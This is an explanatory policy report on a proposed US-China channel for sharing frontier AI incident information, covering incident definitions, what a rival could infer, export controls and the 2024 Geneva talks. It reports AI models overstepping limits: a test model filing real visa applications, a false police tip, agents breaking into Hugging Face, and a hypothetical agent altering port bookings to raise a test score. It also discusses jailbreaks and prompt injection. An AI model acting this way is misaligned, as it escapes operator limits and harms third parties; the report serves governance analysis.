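# Prospects for United States–China exchange of information about frontier AI incidents

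## What an exchange of AI incident information would involve

The United States and China lead the world in AI investment, research and deployment. Both treat their position in AI as a matter of national security (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025), so each has reason to keep quiet when one of its systems fails. In September 2026 their presidents nevertheless agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a series of talks on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and the Chinese government calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the two official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The names differ only in wording, because an executive order told US agencies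 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) the new term covers the same technologies as the old.

### Incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or breaks a limit set for the system. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

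Broken limits belong in the definition because some instructive events hurt nobody. In October 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them. This was still an incident because the model had acted outside the limits its operator had set. If Anthropic had noticed the failure and cut the connection before the model reached the real form, the event would have been a near miss.

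The closest thing to an official American definition of an AI incident appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agencies for standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity. It defines an "SI control incident" as one or more AI agents (systems that can act on their own in pursuit of a goal) taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of an incident when one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. The agencies' examples extend beyond hacking to unauthorised financial transactions and the manipulation of physical machinery, according to National Law Review's *When the AI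 Agent Goes Off-Script*.

That definition is too narrow for a channel between governments. It leaves out cases where an attacker steers the system, for instance by prompt injection (planting instructions in material that the model will read). The agencies excluded these cases to isolate those where the agent itself departs from its task. But a government whose power grid has just failed will want information from the other side regardless of whether anyone intended the failure.

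### Four kinds of event

It helps to sort events by who, if anyone, intended them.

The visa applications are an example of unintended behaviour in training or testing. The developer usually knows far more about such an event than anyone else, and outsiders may never hear of it unless the developer tells them.

A deployment accident happens once customers are using a system for ordinary work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. He expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents like this that cause serious physical or economic harm.

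Misuse by non-state actors occurs when criminals, terrorists or others not acting for a government use an AI system to do harm. The system may work as designed.

Use by a state means that an army, an intelligence service or people working for them use an AI system against another country. A government that gave notice of such an event would be reporting its own actions.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, made a simpler distinction to VOA, between accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Her distinction is easier to apply, but it groups ransomware gangs with foreign defence ministries, and the two call for opposite handling, since a government may welcome help catching a gang.

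In the first hours of an incident, the victim often cannot tell what caused it. A hospital whose computers have stopped working sees the same failure whether an AI agent escaped from a test, a customer's agent went wrong, or a criminal or foreign officer ordered an agent to attack. An early message could therefore go out at once if it reported only what had happened, but would be late or wrong if it also had to state the cause.

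### What one government could send the other

Suppose that an American company is testing an AI agent and the agent gets into a Chinese port's booking system. The US government could pass on five kinds of information, each of which would generally reveal more than the one before. The examples below are invented.

| Form of exchange | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A short, prompt message that an incident has happened or is under way | "An AI agent under test in the United States entered computers at a port in Ningbo at about 04:00 today." |
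| Description of effects | What the event did, to whom and how widely | "The agent changed some 300 container bookings; it did not reach the cranes." |
| Defensive indicators | Traces by which the other side can find and block the activity | "It connects from these four internet addresses and leaves a scheduled task called sync-b." |
| Post-incident review | A later and fuller account of what happened, why, and what the developer changed | "A wrongly set proxy left the test network open for nine hours; an outside engineer now checks it before each run." |
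| Technical evidence | Raw records, such as logs | "Attached is every command that the agent issued between 02:00 and 13:00." |

A notification reveals little more than that something went wrong and that the sender knows about it. The effects are mostly on the receiver's own machines, where its engineers could in time find them anyway. Indicators are more sensitive because they reveal what the sender can detect, and an attacker who obtains them can change methods. A review exposes weaknesses at the developer. Full logs can show how a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, works through a long task. This order from least to most sensitive is approximate, since a heavily edited review may disclose less than a complete set of indicators.

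American companies that follow the October practices will have the information needed for even the most revealing forms of exchange, because the practices include tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. But Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Such a report would also interest a rival government.

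A rule that governments should notify each other "promptly" would be ambiguous unless they also agreed on when to start measuring the delay, such as from the incident or from its detection. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, which was fairly quick after detection but very slow after the event. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

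The two governments would also need to agree on a notification threshold, the level of severity above which one must notify the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. By that test, the hypothetical port case would cross the threshold as soon as the agent gained access. If the threshold were serious physical or economic harm, as in Chan's account, 300 altered bookings might well fall below it. The lower threshold would bring earlier warning but many more notifications, some about minor incidents. Sisson added that both leaders should be told quickly if an incident involved nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure.

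### The bodies that would hold or pass on the information

In the United States, the White House has taken the lead. On 4 October 2026 President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority, and the force is considering whether to make it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is designing how companies would report incidents. However, the force is not a regulator, and no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

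US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel with China should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which they could do without either admitting to a failure.

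The Commerce Department administers export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. It also contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the federal body that tests AI models. That body began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation still appears on its web page. That page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. It leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, and it assesses both American and foreign models. Developers work with it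 under voluntary agreements. Delo puts its budget at $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

CAISI's place in the government may also be changing. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move would bring the people who understand the test results closer to those who decide what to tell Beijing.

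China's foreign ministry conducts diplomacy and would ordinarily send any formal message to another government. The commerce ministry handles trade, including disputes over chips. Both ministries objected when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers in November 2026 (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither is the obvious source of technical knowledge about a failure inside a Chinese laboratory.

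That knowledge would more likely reach the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, or the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Cyberspace Administration has recently called for safety testing, monitoring of models' behaviour and safeguards against loss of control. But Delo describes oversight as spread across these two bodies, the planning commission, the science ministry and others, with no central authority for AI safety. Many of the best technical experts work in research institutes that have no power to demand a company's logs. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that acts as counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, could give American testers someone to talk to, but it is not a regulator.

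Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who might work through existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Among existing American institutions, CAISI is the natural candidate. In China, diplomats, regulators and technical experts belong to different organisations, and somebody would have to connect them before China could send a message quickly.

Diplomats distinguish Track I talks, which are between officials, from Track II talks, which are between scientists or other experts who do not speak for their governments. The Geneva talks of May 2024 were Track I. Siddiqui and colleagues give the International Dialogues on AI Safety as an example of Track II. Participants in those dialogues issued a statement in Beijing proposing "red lines" for AI systems, including autonomous replication and the deception of regulators. People in Track II can work out what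 a useful incident report would look like, but they cannot bind a government to send one.

### Open-weight and closed models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and test it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI then assessed it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets customers use the model only through a service.

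Whether a model's weights are open affects who has anything to report. The developer of a closed model can log what customers do with it, and can restrict or withdraw the service after an incident. A foreign government that wants to know how the model failed depends largely on what the developer will release. If the weights are open, the government can look for weaknesses itself, but the developer normally cannot see what happens on other people's computers and cannot recall the copies. If a criminal used GLM-5.2 on a rented server, for example, the server's owner would have the evidence, quite possibly in a third country.

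### Main events, November 2023 to November 2026

- November 2023: The United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, at a summit in Britain.
- November 2023: Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in California, agree to hold government talks on AI.
- March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a US-led resolution on safe AI, which China co-sponsors.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
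- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- 14–15 May 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- July 2026: Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models break into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.
- 21 July 2026: Reuters first reports plans for an official AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026).
- 25 September 2026: The White House announces the SI Dialogue and the incident channel.
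- 26 September 2026: China's State Council confirms both.
- 29 September 2026: Leading US AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- 4 October 2026: Trump sets up the Super Intelligence Force.
- 16 October 2026: NIST, NSA and CISA publish their practices for handling control incidents.
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.
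- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety risks.
- November 2026, after the Shenzhen meeting: Bessent reports an unwritten agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

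## Why both governments hide model failures: export controls, research security and rivalry

A rival state will read a report about a failed AI system to learn about both the system and the company that built it. It could infer some things reliably but would have to guess at others. The hypothetical case of the American test agent in the Ningbo port's booking system helps to distinguish the two.

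### What a rival can infer from a failure report

A Chinese analyst learns from even the shortest notification that an American agent can get into a working commercial system without anyone telling it to, because it has already done so. The Chinese side also knows how well the port had defended itself, so it can judge the difficulty of the break-in better than the sender can. But the break-in establishes only the agent's minimum capability. Unless the report gives the number of attempts, the analyst cannot tell an agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from a far more capable one that succeeds every second time. The analyst also learns little about what the agent cannot do, since the developer may have been running it with safeguards on or with little computing power.

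The training method is much harder to work out. Suppose the agent altered the bookings to raise its score on a test. The behavior might have come from training that rewarded high scores, examples of cheating in the training text, or a badly worded instruction that day. A rival that knows only the effects has to guess which it was, whereas a root-cause analysis would identify the cause.

Raw logs carry a further risk, because the receiver can train a model on them. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, and a log of an agent's actions is a collection of such outputs. A few thousand commands from one incident would help a rival little, though. By comparison, Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's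 *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. An incident log would matter mainly if it came from an unreleased model, which a rival cannot query through fraudulent accounts.

A rival probably gains most from learning where the safeguards are weak. A method that has got past them will usually keep working until the developer fixes the flaw, so the information is reliable but soon out of date. Its value also depends on how much the method unlocks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards: narrow ones, which extract some forbidden help in particular circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for its Fable 5 model but that somebody probably would in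 time. A government that shared a working universal jailbreak before it was fixed would in effect share the abilities behind the safeguards. A narrow one might give the rival only a few software flaws that it could have found with another model.

A post-incident review also gives a rival information about the developer's security. If a misconfigured proxy left the test network open for nine hours, the rival can be sure that nobody was checking the proxy and that staff took nine hours to notice. The rival would only be speculating if it concluded that the company's security is poor in general, or that a spy could steal its model weights, since even a careful company can have a single lapse. Detection times are probably the most useful detail for a spy, because they suggest how long an intruder could work before anyone noticed.

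The size of the developer's lead is the hardest thing to infer from a failure report. The report shows that a model had an ability by a certain date. If an American model did something in March and the best Chinese model first manages it in November, the Chinese developers were at least eight months behind on that task, and perhaps more, since the American model may have had the ability for some time before it misbehaved. But a rival can calculate this only in hindsight and for one task at a time. When the report arrives, a rival that cannot yet do the same learns that it is behind, but not by how much. It also learns that the ability is achievable, which may be enough for it to move money and people towards developing it.

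### What Washington is protecting

American officials would weigh these risks against a policy of slowing Chinese developers down. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has widened its controls on advanced chips, with some reversals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes.

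The newest of these controls came into force on 19 November 2026, three days after the department filed it. The department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips from renting them in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia (BIS 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

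The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore around 760 H100s, a small number for training a frontier model. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750. The count includes linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the operator later rents them to a Chinese company. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops,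 which suggests that its target is advanced AI more than Chinese computing in general.

The rule gives both sides more reason to withhold information about incidents. An American root-cause analysis might describe a training shortcut that had worked too well, and a shortcut that lets a developer do more with fewer chips weakens the controls. China's problem is more immediate, because an honest review of a Chinese failure would include where the model had been running. If it had been running on 900 rented H100s in Johor, the review would also be evidence in a licensing case. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Treasury Secretary Bessent, who wants prompt warnings from Beijing, heads a department that might use such a review against it.

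On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls beyond chips to two AI models, ordering Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company switched both models off for every customer in response. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

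Under a long-standing principle of US export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export". An engineer in San Francisco may therefore need a licence to show a Chinese colleague a document that she can freely show an American colleague.

A report of a weakness prompted the June order. Amazon had found a jailbreak and the government learned of it, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As far as the company could tell, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If Anthropic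 was right, the government had mistaken a weak inference about dangerous abilities for a strong one.

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report any malicious activity to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that the department kept the right to reconsider its decision if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

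The episode could hinder an incident channel in two ways. If the department was prepared, even briefly, to stop a foreign employee from using Fable, it would be unlikely to let anyone send Beijing instructions for defeating Fable's safeguards. Other developers have also seen a company's two best models taken off the market for more than two weeks because of one reported flaw. That gives them a reason to delay telling Washington about the next flaw, which Washington can't share with Beijing until it learns of it.

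The law gives companies little help in judging what is safe to say. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of certain AI models. The government never enforced it, and the November rule has abolished it. A company lawyer can therefore no longer use that category to start assessing whether a draft incident report contains controlled information about a model. The lawyer's only guide is a control that the government imposed by letter on a Friday evening in June.

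The dispute over distillation has made American officials even more protective. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He said they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The day before, a House committee advanced a bill that would require the government to assess such extraction and publicly list those responsible, and would allow sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese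 firms in a joint advisory.

China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, that the technique is neutral, and that Washington was applying a double standard to protect a monopoly over computing power (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, Beijing had already accused US firms of training their own models on Chinese examples (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

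The two governments are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is common, and a company may distil its own models, or anyone else's with permission. The American complaint is mainly about fake accounts and evasion, so defending the technique does not answer it. However, the figure of 16 million exchanges comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

Whoever is right, the accusation makes it harder to share defensive indicators. Developers catch fraudulent accounts and criminals in much the same way, by spotting patterns in how they register, pay and phrase their requests. If Washington sent Beijing the patterns that had exposed a criminal gang, it would have to assume that they might reach the developers it accuses of distillation. Beijing also has reason for caution, because two of the three agencies behind the advisory, the NSA and CISA, helped write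 the American guidance on control incidents. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether those agencies would use a Chinese incident report to improve safety or to gather evidence against Chinese developers.

Suspicion now extends to personal contact. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports of an affair with a Chinese executive. US intelligence believes she was spying for China, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. This is an allegation, and the report does not accuse Huang of passing on secrets. Trump played the matter down, and Bessent later said it had not come up in the meeting with Xi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

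Even when unproven, such allegations strengthen the case for research security, meaning measures to stop a rival state from exploiting research results, data and staff. An incident channel needs engineers on each side who know their counterparts well enough to call them at night. After the Huang affair, an American engineer might reasonably worry about how such calls would look to a counter-intelligence officer.

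### What Beijing is protecting

Chinese law makes it safer for engineers and companies to keep quiet about AI failures. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have adverse effects if disclosed. A regulator's file on an AI accident could qualify even if nobody had classified it. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer that gave its logs to the FBI without that approval could be breaking the law. Companies must also pass a security assessment before sending abroad what the authorities class as "important data".

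The Chinese government itself can still tell Washington about an incident, but the information must first reach an official with the authority to release it, and that official must decide to do so. This could take hours or weeks, and an urgent notification must go out within hours.

Travel limits also restrict informal exchange. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might disclose confidential information about China's progress or be detained by the Americans. If the advice still holds, the people who could explain a puzzling failure are among those least likely to meet an American colleague.

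Beijing also has reason to fear that an admitted failure would justify more controls. In an interview on 20 November, just after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent praised Xi's agreement on human control of military AI, but also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. A Chinese report that one of the country's models had acted outside its limits would support his argument. Members of Congress would also find it useful. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that the Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November midterms, are signalling that they will press for stricter chip controls from January.

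The Chinese government does not accept that the existing controls have much to do with security. Its commerce ministry said on 17 November that the United States had stretched the concept of national security, abused export controls and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, calls the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and says that it unreasonably suppresses China's high-tech industries. Chinese officials use "long-arm jurisdiction" to mean the application of American law to dealings outside America. This objection has some merit. When a Malaysian operator rents computing power to a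 Chinese company, neither is American, and Washington bases its claim to authority on the chips being used. Washington answers that without such a claim its restrictions on shipments would have little effect.

Chinese scholars have read the distillation charge in the same way. An analysis published by Fudan University (2026) treats the April memo as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease at China's progress, especially its open models. Someone who holds this view would expect the United States to use a failure report to support its next restriction, and would have little trust in a promise to use it only for safety.

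Such a promise would be hard to keep even if the American official made it sincerely. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have disagreed over chip restrictions, and Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that struggles between departments had helped drive the November rule. If the Treasury promised to keep a Chinese report out of export-control decisions, Chinese officials would still have to ask whether it bound the Commerce Department, let alone Congress.

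Chinese officials also worry about public order and their own careers. In the SARS epidemic of 2003, they understated the number of cases until the outbreak was too large to hide, and the government then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. A local official who hears of an AI failure at a favoured company today might learn from that to report it early, or to hope that nobody finds out. The government has also promoted AI as a national success, and Chinese developers compete for users abroad. If a notification to Washington leaked, the Chinese public might learn of a domestic accident from the American press.

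Still, Beijing has something to gain from talking. According to Bloomberg's account of the Shenzhen summit, China's leaders want to slow the run of new controls and see their relationship with Trump as the best way to do so. Days after the chip rule, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI, although Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, notes that the chip dispute remained unresolved. An incident channel could be a fairly easy way for Beijing to keep Trump interested, as long as its first messages do not give his colleagues a reason for further restrictions.

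### What secrecy costs

A failure found in one country's AI systems will often exist in the other's too, contrary to what the argument for secrecy assumes. Companies in both countries use much of the same open-source software, and an attack that hijacks an American agent through planted text may well work on a Chinese one. Anthropic said in June that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks of some kind. If some Chinese models did learn from millions of Claude's answers, as the distillation charge alleges, they may have picked up some of Claude's faults along with its abilities. A government that hides a shared failure also leaves foreign systems exposed, including those that its own companies and citizens use.

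Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because American companies already publish a good deal. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it outlined the jailbreak and disclosed that it required customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. A hostile reader could infer from this a weak point in the safeguards and something about how the company monitors its users. When the company disclosed the visa applications, it revealed to every foreign intelligence service that one of its models could find and complete a live government form, and that a test environment had not stopped it. Notifying Beijing of the same facts would have revealed only what it could soon read online.

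Publishing information is sometimes legally easier than sharing it privately. US export rules generally do not cover information that a company has made public without restriction, so an American developer can usually post an account of a failure on its website without a licence. Sending the same technical details privately to a Chinese company might require one.

Security officials reasonably reply that voluntary publication differs from a duty to report. A company that publishes voluntarily chooses the incident and the timing. It can fix the vulnerability first, have its lawyers remove whatever would help an attacker, and withhold the failure that would reveal the most. A duty to report would cover that failure too, perhaps while the vulnerability was still open. It would also make silence informative. If Washington had to report every incident above a threshold and sent nothing for a year,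 Beijing could conclude that either nothing serious had happened or Washington was cheating. Under voluntary publication, Beijing could infer very little from the same silence. A duty to report also invites further questions, which officials must either answer or visibly refuse to answer.

The objection is convincing for logs and detailed reviews of safeguards, but much weaker for a short notice about harm in the other country. If an American AI agent has altered bookings at the port of Ningbo, a notice mainly saves the port's engineers time finding the changes. The two governments could also address the objection by requiring a report of the effects immediately and of the cause only after the repair.

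American officials who fear a one-sided exchange should compare it with the current arrangement, in which Chinese analysts can read what American companies publish about their failures and owe nothing in return. Chinese developers appear to publish much less about their own failures, so requiring both governments to send even brief notices would probably give Washington more new information than it gave Beijing.

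## The May 2024 Geneva talks and why they had no second round

The United States and China had held official talks on AI once before, for a single day. The talks grew out of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) said that the leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported an agreement to set up a government dialogue on AI but did not give its purpose, so the two governments had not publicly agreed on what the talks would be about.

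Biden also told Xi at Woodside that the United States would continue to prevent its advanced technologies from being used against it. The leaders listed export control enforcement as a subject for separate working-level consultations, where Chinese officials could have raised at least part of their complaint about US restrictions, but they raised it at the AI talks anyway.

### What analysts proposed before the talks

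Graham Webster and Ryan Hass foresaw this problem in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written between the Woodside summit and the Geneva session. They warned that the dialogue could turn into "another forum for ritual airing of grievances", and advised both governments to leave out American chip controls and China's use of machine learning for domestic surveillance. Since "AI" could mean anything from autonomous weapons to face-swapping apps, they wanted officials to pick a few solvable problems.

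Their suggestions were fairly modest. The two militaries could develop common expectations about testing AI systems before deploying them, and the governments could agree that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. Experts could write standards for sharing data on climate or disease, using techniques that let a developer train a model on personal information without seeing it. They could also make the two countries' labels for AI-generated content compatible.

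Webster and Hass did not propose exchanging information about incidents. Their idea for sharing data comes closest, because it also addresses how to let a rival use information without handing over the sensitive part. But the techniques it relies on work on large collections of records, and an incident report describes a single event.

The omission is understandable because there was much less to report in early 2024. People mostly used frontier models to answer questions and write text, and few developers had an agent that could break into another company's computers.

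### Seven hours in Geneva

American officials lowered expectations before the meeting, telling reporters that they sought no joint statement or technical collaboration and that US "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Breaking Defense, *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk*, 2024). The Chinese foreign ministry announced a broader agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024), the last of which left room to discuss chips.

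The delegations met in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. They talked for seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). The table draws on the White House readout, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and on the Chinese readout as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

| | United States | China |
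|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other bodies present | Commerce Department | Science ministry; planning commission; Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
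| Main theme | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and open lines of communication about risk | AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, and global governance led by the United Nations |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |

Both governments called the discussion constructive and acknowledged that AI carried risks. But neither reported agreeing on a definition of those risks, a point of contact, a date for another meeting or any exchange of data. Geopolitechs summed up the result as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome".

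The American complaint about misuse was the closest thing to incident information in either readout. The White House did not say publicly what China had done, when, or to whom. If the American delegates were no more specific during the talks, Chinese officials had nothing to investigate. The complaint also concerned use by a state, the kind of event a government is least likely to admit.

### A second round agreed but never held

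The exchange of complaints did not end the dialogue. On 27 and 28 August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, in Beijing. The Chinese side said afterwards that the two men had agreed, among other things, to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. It was to take place "at an appropriate time" (Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*).

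The May 2024 Geneva talks had no second round. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that two years had passed since the governments' last dialogue on AI safety (*How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*). By then, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to start a new one.

Beijing does not seem to have cancelled the second round. In July 2024 it publicly suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, but a month later Chinese officials promised to continue the talks on AI.

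### Why the talks stalled

One explanation is that the two delegations came to discuss different things. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans wanted a detailed conversation about AI's most extreme risks, while the Chinese officials wanted export controls lifted. He adds that in 2024 Washington rejected "chips for safety", a bargain in which it would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, was writing two years after the talks, but official statements from the time largely support him. Before leaving for Geneva, American officials ruled out bargaining over the controls, and the Chinese foreign ministry reported that its delegation objected to the controls at the talks.

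The disagreement over chips explains why the session produced so little. It is a less convincing reason for the lack of a second round, because Beijing agreed to one afterwards. It may still have mattered indirectly, since neither government had much reason to hurry if Washington would not discuss chips and Beijing cared mainly about them.

Another proposed explanation is China's choice of delegates. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes Geneva as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials, which let the discussion drift into politics and trade. The foreign ministry did lead the Chinese delegation, but the White House's list shows that four Chinese bodies with technical or industrial responsibilities also attended, including the internet regulator. The delegation had roughly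 nine officials from six organisations, so each of those four bodies could have sent only one or two people.

The choice of lead probably limited what China could offer. Yang's department manages relations with a region of the world and has no authority over AI developers. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the foreign ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the regulators and planners who manage Chinese AI. Yang could state China's position but could hardly promise that the Cyberspace Administration would tell Washington about an accident.

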